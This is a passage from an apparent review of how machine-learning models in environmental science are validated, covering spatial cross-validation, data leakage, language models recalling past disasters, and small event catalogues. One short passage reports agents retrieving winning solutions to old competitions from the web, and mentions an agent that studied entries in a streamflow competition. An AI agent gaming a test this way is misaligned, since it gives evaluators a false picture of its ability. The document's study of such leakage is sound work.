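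The R² of 0.53 is about right for forest beside an inventory plot, and the R² of 0.14 for forest some 50 km away. Neither value gives the accuracy of the whole map, which depends on how much forest lies at each distance. Blocking estimates how well the model would do in a new region about as far away as the blocks are wide, which is a legitimate question but not the one most readers of a map have in mind.

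A probability sample also has limits, because it gives one average for the whole area it covers, and that average can hide large differences between, say, climate zones. The bigger problem is that such samples hardly exist. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) find it hard to imagine anyone ever collecting one worldwide for a variable that is measured by digging up soil or counting worms. Most of the dispute is therefore about which test is best when there is no probability sample.

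### Splits matched to the distances on the map

In 2022 Milà and colleagues proposed that the test should reproduce the distances over which the model will have to predict. Their method held out one point at a time and removed just enough of its neighbours to get the distances right overall. This meant training as many models as there were data points. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the idea to ordinary cross-validation with k parts. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, this cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. The algorithm has six steps:

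1. Measure the distance from every pixel of the map to its nearest training point, and calculate the share of pixels within each distance r. Call this curve G_map(r).
2. Draw the same curve for the training points, using the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. If it doesn't lie significantly above G_map(r), the samples are not clustered, and the algorithm returns a random split and stops.
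3. Otherwise, group the training points by their coordinates into q clusters. Do this for 100 values of q, from k up to the number of points.
4. For each q, combine the clusters into k parts. The algorithm lines the clusters up along the direction in which the points are most spread out and assigns neighbours in the line to different parts.
5. For each of these candidate splits, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point still in training, and draw the curve G_test(r).
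6. Choose the split with the smallest W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr, which is the area between the two curves.

If every held-out point lay 5 km from its nearest training point and every map pixel lay 60 km from its nearest, W would be 55 km. Using a few large clusters puts held-out points far from the training points, as blocking does, while using many small clusters comes close to a random split. The algorithm searches between these extremes for the split that best fits the map.

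Meyer and colleagues show the effect with a demonstration map of plant species richness in South America. Random splits gave an R² of 0.71 and a typical error of 24 species, while matched splits gave 0.47 and 33 species. They then used the matched splits to choose predictors, which left five of the original eleven and raised the matched R² to 0.52. That figure is probably a little high, since the same splits chose the predictors. Both versions had an R² of 0.71 under random splits, which therefore did not show that the simpler model predicted better away from its training data.

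Random splits can also favour the worse model. In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) fitted 12,800 random forests to simulated data, some of which used coordinates or similar stand-ins for location as predictors. Random cross-validation generally ranked the models with these stand-ins higher, even where the stand-ins made predictions worse. Probability samples and matched splits ranked the models correctly. Tippett's El Niño forecasts had the same problem in time rather than space.

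Matching by distance works less well over large areas. In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that W accounted for 60–73% of the variation in the error of the estimated accuracy. In simulations across Europe, it accounted for only 28%, and matched splits overestimated accuracy when the samples were strongly clustered. Over a continent, two places equally far from the nearest plot can have very different climates.

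The method also requires knowing in advance which area will be mapped, and it can only test predictions over distances found between the samples. If all the samples lie within 50 km of each other, no split can test a prediction 300 km away. If the samples form a few distant clusters, a split can test predictions over long distances, but it provides only a few independent comparisons.

All four critics who signed the rebuttal also helped look for a remedy. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) tried giving less weight to densely sampled places and using statistical models of how errors vary in space. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, both approaches still missed the true accuracy by a wide margin under some sampling designs. blockCV, a software package that ecologists commonly use for spatial blocking, now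 also offers distance matching.

### A comparison under four sampling designs

In their 2026 paper, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer repeated and extended the Amazon experiment, again with random forests and 28 predictors. They placed the training points in four ways: at random, with some areas left empty, in clusters, and entirely outside the region to be mapped. They ran each design 100 times and compared each method's estimated error with the true error over the whole map.

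A probability sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error under all four designs by construction. Random cross-validation was reliable when the training points were randomly placed but tended to understate the error in the other designs. Blocking put the test points too far from the training points in every design except the last, and it severely overstated the error when the training points were randomly placed or nearly so. Matched splits gave reliable estimates in the first three designs.

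In the fourth design, where the model had to predict an entirely new region, all three kinds of cross-validation underestimated its error. The matched splits came much closer than random ones to the right distances, but every held-out point still came from the sampled region. The new region had combinations of climate, soil and vegetation that were absent from the training data. A random forest predicts poorly for such combinations because it averages training values and can't continue a trend beyond them. The relation between predictors and biomass may also change from one region to the next. Cross-validation doesn't test the model under these conditions, so it misses the errors they cause. Wadoux and colleagues had objected that blocking forces a model to extrapolate, but in this design even blocking required less extrapolation than predicting the new region did.

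Distance alone is therefore an incomplete guide to how hard a prediction is. A modeller can correct for samples that include every environment on the map in the wrong proportions, but if some environments are missing altogether, the modeller can honestly claim accuracy only for the environments that were sampled.

### Target-weighted cross-validation

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, correct the proportions by changing how much each test error counts. Their method, target-weighted cross-validation, describes every prediction by its distance to the nearest training point and by environmental conditions such as elevation or population density. It sorts each of these descriptors into classes and chooses weights so that every class has the same share among the test predictions as among the pixels of the map:

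Σ wᵢ g(Tᵢ) = m, with Σ wᵢ = 1

estimated error = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the description of test prediction i, g(Tᵢ) records the classes it belongs to, m holds the shares of those classes on the map, and Lᵢ is the squared error.

Suppose 80% of the test predictions are within 10 km of a training point, with an average squared error of 4, and the other 20% are farther away, with an average squared error of 16. The unweighted average is 6.4. If only 20% of the map is within 10 km of a training point, each near prediction should count a quarter as much and each far one four times as much. The weighted average is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 16 = 13.6, so the typical error (the square root of the average) rises from 2.5 to 3.7.

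With several descriptors, the method adjusts the weights for each in turn until all the shares agree, as pollsters do for age, sex and region. This matches the shares for each descriptor separately, but not necessarily for combinations of descriptors. The test predictions must also include enough distant cases to weight, so Brenning and Suesse hold out points with buffers of varying size.

They tried the method on simulated landscapes with 200 samples each. When the samples were clustered, matching by distance alone removed the bias. Distance matching failed when the samples were concentrated towards one end of an environmental gradient along which the errors also grew. Only target weighting and a related technique that estimates the weights with a classifier stayed nearly unbiased throughout. Both used the buffered test predictions.

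Their real example is a map of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic and industry, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. The weighted estimates of error were typically 15–35% lower than the others, so ordinary cross-validation seems to have been too pessimistic, the reverse of the biomass case. This is probably because pollution is harder to predict in cities, where the variance of the errors was about three times as high as in the countryside. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If squared errors average 1 in the countryside and 3 in cities, they average 2 over a test set that is half urban and 1.04 over a map that is 2% urban. The typical error would then be 28% lower on the map than in the test.

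Nobody has a random sample of German air to confirm the lower figure. Its effective sample size was also only 63, because a small number of rural stations received most of the weight. The result also depends on whether the average is taken over land or people. Averaging over land area suits a question about the countryside as a whole, but a health agency that wants to know how much pollution people breathe should weight by population, which would give cities more weight.

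### The area of applicability

Weights can't compensate for environments that are missing from the samples. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed marking these environments on the map and making no accuracy claim there. The rest of the map is the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

The calculation starts by putting all predictors on a common scale, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each by its importance in the trained model, so that a difference in a variable the model hardly uses counts for little. For every pixel it finds the most similar training point and computes a dissimilarity index:

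DI = distance to the most similar training point ÷ average distance between training points

These distances measure differences in environmental conditions, not kilometres. In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, a new place is 2.46 units from its nearest training point and the training points are on average 2.29 units apart, so the index is 2.46/2.29, or 1.07. An index of 0 means that the new place has exactly the same conditions as a training point.

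The cut-off comes from the cross-validation. For each training point, the method calculates the index using only points in other parts of the split, which gives the dissimilarities that the test covered. The 2020 version sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. According to the software paper *waywiser* (2023), the version published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for spotting outliers. Pixels above the cut-off fall outside the area.

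Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true values. The true error agreed with the cross-validation error on average inside the area and was considerably larger outside it. In one task with 50 training sites and values between 0 and 1, cross-validation gave an error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside and 0.10 overall. These rounded figures imply that only about 4% of the map lay outside the area, but that part accounted for around half of the total squared error. The index was high in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway. Disagreement among the random forest's trees, a popular measure of uncertainty, did not follow the true errors.

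The area depends on how the modeller splits the data. In a second example, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 clusters. Random splits gave an estimated error of 0.021, and leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. The random splits also gave a considerably smaller area. The true error was 0.024 within that area and 0.043 within the other, so each estimate was nearly right for its own part of the map. A good score from a random split of clustered data can therefore be fair if the map stops close to the samples, but it is misleading beside a map of a whole continent. In the 2026 Amazon simulation, cross-validation likewise came closer to the true error once Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer counted only the pixels inside the area.

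The simulated variables in the European tests depended entirely on the predictors, which makes the method look better than it would on real data. In a real forest, biomass also depends on things that no satellite records, such as past logging. A region can therefore match the training data in every predictor and still differ in biomass, and the index would not detect it. A high index shows only that nobody has tested the model in such conditions, and the prediction may still be right. The index also doesn't account for how many training points are nearby, so a single unusual plot can bring a whole type of landscape inside the limit. The software that Meyer and colleagues describe now reports the number of nearby training points too.

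The excluded areas can be large for global maps. The nematode map covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although it was trained on no samples from either. Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues found in *Global maps from local data* (2022) that dropping predictors that didn't help spatial prediction made such models applicable to more of the world, with little loss of quality in well-sampled regions. They still concluded in their 2023 paper that reliable global maps without gaps were not possible with the available samples.

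Gaps also matter to later users, because one map often becomes an input to the next. The nematode model used global soil maps as predictors, and those soil maps had used modelled climate maps. Meyer and Pebesma argued in 2022 that each map should have shown where its quality was poor or unknown, because otherwise the next team treats every pixel as a measurement.

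## Leakage: how information about the test reaches the model

Besides neighbouring test points, information about the test can reach a model through the choice of predictors, a duplicated record or a later correction to a database. Modellers can usually fix these errors by redoing the analysis with a stricter split. Language models pose a harder problem because their training text describes past earthquakes, storms and floods in detail.

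### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship won't hold for the cases the scientific claim is about, so the test score is usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The first four in the table occur when a modeller doesn't keep training and test data separate at every step, and the last three occur when the test set doesn't represent the cases in the claim.

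| Type of leakage | How it could happen in environmental science |
|---|---|
| No test set | A modeller reports how closely a flood model fits the years it trained on. |
| Processing training and test data together | A modeller fills gaps in a river record with averages that include the test years. |
| Choosing predictors on training and test data together | A forecaster searches all years for ocean regions that correlate with rainfall, then cross-validates a model built on those regions. |
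| Duplicates | Two merged catalogues list the same earthquake, and one copy ends up in the test set. |
| Illegitimate predictors | A model predicts how large a wildfire will grow from the number of firefighters eventually sent. |
| Temporal leakage | A model that "forecasts" the 1997 El Niño has trained on data from 1998 to 2020. |
| Dependence between training and test samples | Samples of the same soil appear in both sets. |
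| Sampling bias in the test set | A team tests a global carbon map only at flux towers. |

Whether the last three are errors depends on the claim. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan accept dependent samples if the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. Wadoux and colleagues made a similar argument about maps. Sampling bias gives the model no information about the test, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores in the same way.

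Illegitimate predictors are hard to spot because they look like any other column in a table. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes a simple model that seemed able to predict which late-stage cancer trials would be completed, but most of its skill came from a registry field that recorded the outcome. The remedy is to check what every input looked like on the forecast date. Environmental scientists need to do this too, because agencies often revise earthquake magnitudes and river flows long after the first report.

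In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The latest version of their list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University, May 2024), has 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found dependent training and test data in all 17 satellite-imaging papers it covered. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* (AI Snake Oil) that the total is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. The list can't show how common leakage is overall, since it includes only fields where someone has looked for it.

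Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four studies in which complex models had predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. They could not have found any of these errors by reading the papers, so a careful description of methods is weak evidence that a study is free of leakage.

### Choosing predictors before splitting the data

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard demonstration in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. There are 50 cases, half in each of two classes, and 5,000 predictors made of random noise. The cases could be 25 wet and 25 dry seasons, and the predictors 5,000 ocean measurements with no influence on rain. No model can do better than a 50% error rate on new cases. A modeller uses all 50 cases to select the 100 predictors most strongly correlated with the class. The modeller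 then cross-validates a classifier that uses those predictors to give each case the class of its nearest neighbour, and gets an estimated error of about 3%.

A rough calculation shows why. With 50 cases, the correlation between a noise predictor and the class has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√49, or 0.14. The strongest 2% of the predictors have correlations above 0.33 in absolute value, with an average of about 0.38. At that average, the means of the two classes differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on each predictor. Across 100 such predictors, the centres of the two classes are √100 × 0.8, or 8, standard deviations apart. A held-out case falls on the correct side because its own class was used to select the predictors.

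Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of lecture notes, calls this the wrong way to do cross-validation. The correct procedure repeats the selection each time:

1. Divide the 50 cases into five parts of ten.
2. Set one part aside and calculate the correlations from the other 40 cases only.
3. Keep the 100 strongest predictors and train the classifier on the 40 cases.
4. Predict the ten cases set aside and record the errors.
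5. Repeat steps 2–4 for each of the other parts, then average the errors.

The estimated error is now about 50%, as it should be. The test measures the whole procedure, including the selection, so it doesn't matter that each round selects a different set of predictors. The modeller can then apply the procedure to all 50 cases to build the final model. It is also safe to discard predictors beforehand for reasons that don't involve the outcome, for example because they hardly vary.

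Seasonal forecasters often select predictors incorrectly. Deman, Koppa and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this in *Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning*, which covers the March–May rains in Somalia, northern Kenya and eastern Ethiopia. They had 34 years of data and searched for areas of ocean and wind whose values correlated with the rain one to three months later. With 34 years, any correlation above about 0.34 passes the usual 5% test. A one-degree map of the ocean has roughly 40,000 cells, so about 2,000 would pass on average even if the ocean had no influence on the rain. Neighbouring cells have similar temperatures, so these chance correlations also form patches that look like physical patterns.

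When Deman and colleagues selected predictors using all 34 years of data, the correlation between predicted and observed rainfall was often above 0.4 for the best model, and their models frequently beat the physics-based system SEAS5. When they repeated the selection within each round of cross-validation, the correlation rarely exceeded 0.2 and all four types of model generally did worse than SEAS5. Selecting from about 27 years instead of 34 makes the stricter test slightly harder, but a strong ocean influence should still be detectable. The higher correlations matched those in earlier East African studies that had selected predictors from the whole record, so some of the skill those studies reported is probably not real.

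### Groups and duplicates

Records that share an origin can leak even if each one is a separate measurement. In *Random data splitting of literature-derived data ignoring group structure*, Chen and Vanderborght (2026) compiled published measurements of how fast soils break down atrazine, a herbicide, giving 329 records from only 77 soils, or about four per soil. If a modeller holds out a random fifth of such records, and a held-out record has three others from the same soil, the chance that at least one of those three is in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%.

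With a random split, R² was 0.835. When Chen and Vanderborght kept all records from each soil on the same side of the split, R² fell to 0.099 and the typical error rose from 0.037 to 0.093. At that R², the typical error for a new soil was only about 5% smaller than if the model had predicted the average every time. The model also overestimated the breakdown rate by about 24%.

Chen and Vanderborght attribute the gap to soil microbes, which the usual physical and chemical measurements don't fully describe. A model can learn from its training records that one soil breaks down atrazine quickly without learning why. Shared laboratory methods could have a similar effect, since records from one soil often come from one study. In either case, the random split gives a fair score for soils already in the database but a misleading one for new soils. The 0.099 is uncertain, because a test set with a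 fifth of the 77 soils has only about 15.

Duplicates are an extreme form of the same problem, and modellers sometimes create them. Landslides are rare, so a dataset might contain 50 slopes that failed and 5,000 that didn't. A common remedy is to copy each failed slope 100 times to make the classes equal. If the modeller makes the copies before splitting the data, almost every failed slope in the test set also has copies in the training set, and a flexible model can memorise all 50. Splitting first and copying only the training cases avoids this.

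Duplicates from merged databases are harder to find because they are rarely identical. Two agencies may report slightly different magnitudes for the same earthquake, and locations several kilometres apart. A search for identical rows will miss the pair, so the modeller has to look for events that are close in both time and place.

Stock, Gregr and Chan (2023), in *Data leakage jeopardizes ecological applications of machine learning*, explain leakage in ecology as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy pattern that works in one dataset and fails elsewhere. For example, a model that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras might learn that deer usually appear in front of a particular group of trees. It would do well on other photographs from the same camera and badly at a new site. Stock and colleagues judge that many ecological applications of machine learning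 suffer from leakage.

Environmental data offer models many shortcuts. In *Confronting data leakage in environmental model optimisation*, Vervoort, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers sample natural systems very sparsely and many variables, such as rainfall and soil moisture, rise and fall together. Long cycles and trends can also change the relationship between predictors and outcome. They argue that the basic calibration and validation split common in hydrology can therefore give biased results. They demonstrate the effect of different splits by forecasting runoff in a river catchment and predicting soil moisture across space.

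### Past disasters in the training text

A language model's training text usually includes news reports, encyclopedia articles and research papers about any large disaster. If a researcher asks the model to "forecast" such an event, it may recall the outcome. A careful split of the researcher's own data doesn't prevent this, because the outcome reached the model through text that the researcher never handled.

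Memory can change how a model interprets new evidence. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, gave 27 models satellite images of 43 sites, taken before and after a disaster at each, and asked whether the images showed damaged buildings. Every building was intact in the earlier images. Without a place name, the models reported damage in 7.4% of these intact scenes. Naming the place raised this to 12.6%, and adding the date of the disaster raised it to 21.6%, although the prompt never mentioned a disaster. Given the same place and date with a plain grey image, the models still reported damage 9.2% of the time.

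The effect was larger for disasters the models knew more about, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the ten models where Chen and colleagues could measure this knowledge. It disappeared when open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, were tested on recent disasters they didn't recognise. This is good evidence that the models were recalling particular events.

Memory also raised the score on scenes with real damage. The models detected damage in 68.5% of these scenes without a place name, 72.7% with the true name, and 54.5% with the name of a place not known for disasters. A benchmark of famous disasters would therefore overstate how well the models detect damage in obscure places, especially if it contained few intact scenes to reveal the false alarms.

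Earthquake researchers have tried to rule out this kind of memory. In *LLMs as World Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models how strongly people had felt the 2014 Napa and 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in different parts of California. The models received each earthquake's magnitude and depth, the location, ground conditions, building data and street photographs. The researchers compared the answers with public reports of shaking, which had existed for years before the test. At county level, the highest correlation was 0.88, but the model that achieved it had a typical error of 2.37 levels on a twelve-level scale. The smallest typical error, 0.77 levels, came from a different model and a different earthquake.

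Li and colleagues tested two of the models for leakage by removing city and state names, and concluded that there was none. But the remaining details, such as magnitude and depth, may identify a well-known earthquake. An error of more than two levels suggests that the model wasn't reproducing the reports, but partial memory could still have helped it rank the places from weak to strong shaking, which is enough to produce a correlation.

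### Events after the training cutoff

The test least prone to leakage uses only events after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* applied this test to the cancer trials. The models recognised most of the older trials and recalled many of their outcomes. On outcomes after the cutoffs, the best model scored about 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5, so it had some skill beyond recall.

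The cutoff itself is uncertain. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users how current the answers are, and that later stages of training can add newer information. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when the prompt gave a later cutoff, the model correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November 2023. It may have guessed the date. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

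This leaves few environmental events to test on. About 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur worldwide each year, and an El Niño develops only every few years. By the time enough events have occurred for a test, developers will usually have replaced the model.

Evaluators often keep events from before a model's training cutoff and compare its performance before and after that date, treating worse performance after it as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes emerged after the cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Relative to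 human forecasters, four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the models having more legitimate knowledge about the period close to their cutoff.

They also prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leakage. Suppose a model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff is 0.15. If leakage can only improve the average, the score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible value. More questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

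A little memory can inflate a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie suppose that memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the improvement is

reduction in Brier score = b₀ × w(2 − w)

where b₀ is the honest Brier score. Suppose a model would honestly have given a flood a 20% chance, and the flood happened. Its score would be (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, the forecast becomes 60% and the score falls to 0.16. Half the memory therefore brings three-quarters of the full benefit. The benefit is greatest for events that were surprising at the time and attracted a lot of coverage afterwards, as many famous disasters did.

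To check the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and by 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted the general pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

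An evaluator can measure leakage against an outside reference. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, whereas memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff indicates leakage. Another method subtracts the change in a second model's scores from the change in the tested model's scores. The second model must be one that can't have seen the outcomes and whose legitimate knowledge ages in the same way. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time and found a sudden drop of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. Their tests of other recent forecasting models found no significant leakage but could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

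The GPT-5.5 estimate used 399 questions from within 90 days of the cutoff. Daily weather or small earthquakes could supply that many cases, but large floods and eruptions could not.

The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects old questions that already have answers, including whether a certain volcano will erupt before 2035. That question can only have an answer by 2026 if the volcano has erupted, so a model that recognizes this kind of test can deduce that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Questions written from old news reports have a related bias, because newspapers seldom mention rivers that don't flood.

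### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can also test models on old events by disguising them. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of forecasts about social and political events, replaces the names and shifts the dates by up to 180 days. Three language models then try to identify the original event. Restoring the real names and dates changed the models' calibration score by only 1.0 point on average. *SocietyBench* takes this to mean that the models didn't rely on remembered names, but the same result would occur if they recognised the events despite the disguise.

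Environmental events are hard to disguise by changing their dates or hiding their locations. Shifting dates by 180 days would move a snowmelt flood from April to October. Shifting them by whole years keeps the seasons right, but the pattern of ocean temperatures may still identify the year. Hiding the location also removes information that a model can legitimately use, such as the terrain and local building styles.

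Removing names probably helps more than removing other details. Chen and colleagues found that the country, coordinates or date alone raised false alarms by less than 2 percentage points, while the place name raised them by 6.5 points and the name of the disaster by 14.2. But the models could also infer a location from the image itself, and they reported more damage in scenes they assigned to countries affected by conflict.

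Giving a model a false place name or date can test whether it is answering from memory. Chen and colleagues changed only the stated date, keeping the image and place name the same. The models reported damage 10.2 points more often for dates after the disaster than for matching dates before it. If the models had not learned about the disaster in training, the change of date should not have affected their answers.

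Telling a model to ignore later events is only partly effective. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' explanations of their forecasts into claims and estimated how much each claim influenced the forecast. Even when three models were told to use only information from before a given date, later information accounted for 1.0–5.2% of the influence, depending on the model. The figure was 0.2–0.6% on questions from after the cutoff, whose outcomes the models could not have remembered.

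### Leakage through web search

An agent with web access can find an outcome even if its language model never learned it. Evaluators usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known answers, retrieving around 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% it returned a page that gave the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

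Some pages had an old publication date but newer content. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed links to recent news beside old articles, or gave the wrong date. Omissions can also leak information. If a page lists a river's major floods up to 2025 and has none for 2022, an agent asked to forecast 2022 can infer that no major flood occurred.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. But leakage was more common with older cutoffs. About 46% of the pages for 2021 contained later information, compared with 27%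 for 2025. Leakage may therefore affect tests on disasters from decades ago even more.

A search engine's ranking can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently, even though the institute only became internationally famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for a small town that later suffered a dam failure might likewise put old engineering reports about the dam at the top.

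Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of search from that of memory by using questions from after every model's training cutoff. With date-filtered search, later information accounted for 17–19% of the influence on the forecasts. Adding a program that checks each claim's date and discards claims that are too recent reduced this to 3–4%. On older questions, where memory could also contribute, the check lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points compared with search alone. It is safer to let the agent search only pages saved before the event, though today's ranking methods could still favour pages that later became important.

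Agents can also find methods that worked on the test. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents tested on old data-science competitions may retrieve the winning solutions from the web. Blocking the competition's name isn't enough, because the same solution may reappear in a later edition. The organisers of MLE-bench, a widely used test of this kind, have paused new submissions partly because of such concerns. In their own test, Jin and colleagues allow only material that the test competition could not have influenced. A similar rule would have kept Flowracle's agent from studying the entries in the 2024 streamflow competition.

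### Weather models and overlapping years

Training fits a weather model's parameters to past storms, even if the model trains only on measurements and can't read about those storms. This matters when the test years overlap with the training years, as most did in the seasonal test of GenCast. To check whether the overlap helped, one could compare GenCast's advantage over a physics-based model in the overlapping winters with its advantage in the later ones. A difficult winter affects both models, so much of the difference in difficulty would cancel out. With six later winters, however, only a very large change would be detectable. Short-range forecasters can make the same comparison with hundreds of start dates a year.

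The starting conditions of a forecast can also contain later information. ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at midnight UTC uses observations made up to nine hours afterwards. A forecast that starts from this estimate has an advantage over one made in real time, especially on the first day.

Agents that build weather and climate models have both kinds of exposure. In the *SciExam* test, the agents received no observations from the test decade, but their language models had probably learned about the strong El Niño of 2015–16 and the long La Niña that began in 2020. The agents' code still had to forecast from ocean data, so this knowledge could affect the forecasts mainly through design choices, such as how strongly the forecasting model responds to early signs of warming. The effect is probably small, but it would be hard to detect in a test with so few events.

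## Small event catalogues and the choice of baseline

Even a test without leakage can show very little if it covers only a handful of large earthquakes, floods or eruptions. A weak baseline makes the results even less informative. In one well-known case, a deep network for forecasting aftershocks did no better than a formula with two adjustable numbers.

### How much a few events can show

If a warning system catches nine of ten floods, the exact 95% interval for its true hit rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. A system with the lower hit rate would catch nine or more of ten floods only 2.5% of the time, and one with the upper rate would catch nine or fewer equally rarely. This result is therefore compatible with a nearly perfect system and with one that misses almost half of all floods. If three of the floods came from the same wet winter, the effective sample size would be smaller and the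 interval wider.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. Suppose an existing system catches 50% of floods and a new one truly catches 80%. With ten floods, the new system has to catch at least nine to pass a one-sided 5% test, because a system with a 50% hit rate would catch eight or more 5.5% of the time. The new system would catch nine or ten only 38% of the time, so the test would usually miss this large improvement. Sixteen floods would raise the power to about 80%. If the existing system caught 70% of floods instead of 50%, reaching the same power would take about 120 floods.

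Low power also inflates the results that reach significance. In the ten-flood test, only hit rates of 90% and 100% are significant, so every significant result overstates the true rate of 80%.

Accuracy is misleading when events are rare. In one earthquake study discussed below, only six of the 2,448 test cases were busy weeks, so a model that always forecasts a quiet week would be right 99.75% of the time. Evaluations are more informative when they report the share of events a model predicted and the share of its alarms that were correct.

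### Earthquakes missing from the catalogue

Seismologists can enlarge a catalogue by including smaller earthquakes, but only down to the completeness magnitude, above which it contains practically every event. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes grows by a factor of 10ᵇ for each one-unit drop in magnitude, with b usually near 1. If, below some magnitude, the recorded numbers fall short of this pattern, the instruments are probably missing events there.

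Igilik (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, used this method on the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) catalogue for the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in Central Asia. The counts peaked at magnitude 4.3, and adding the customary correction of 0.2 gave a completeness magnitude of 4.5. The catalogue has 722 earthquakes at or above 4.5 and another 885 between 3.0 and 4.5. Igilik's estimate of b is 1.42, which implies 10^(1.42 × 1.5), or about 135, times as many earthquakes above 3.0 as above 4.5. The catalogue should therefore have roughly 97,000 earthquakes above 3.0, but it has 1,607. Even with b = 1, the expected number is about 23,000. Lowering the cut-off to 3.0 more than doubles the catalogue but adds only a small and probably uneven sample of the smaller earthquakes.

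Changes in how earthquakes are recorded can also look like changes in how often they occur. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, describe a popular machine-learning dataset for Japan with a magnitude cut-off of 2.5. From 2009 its source recorded only earthquakes above 4.0, so the data show a false drop in small earthquakes. A large earthquake causes a similar problem for a few hours, because its vibrations hide small aftershocks when they are most frequent.

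### A deep network for aftershocks

Seismologists can forecast fairly well how quickly aftershocks die away, but forecasting where they will occur is harder. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) used a deep network to forecast aftershock locations, with data on 199 mainshocks, the large earthquakes that set off aftershocks. They divided the area around each mainshock into cells and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each one. For each cell, the network received the absolute values of the six stress components and the negatives of those values. It had 13,451 adjustable parameters and produced a probability that the cell had at least one aftershock.

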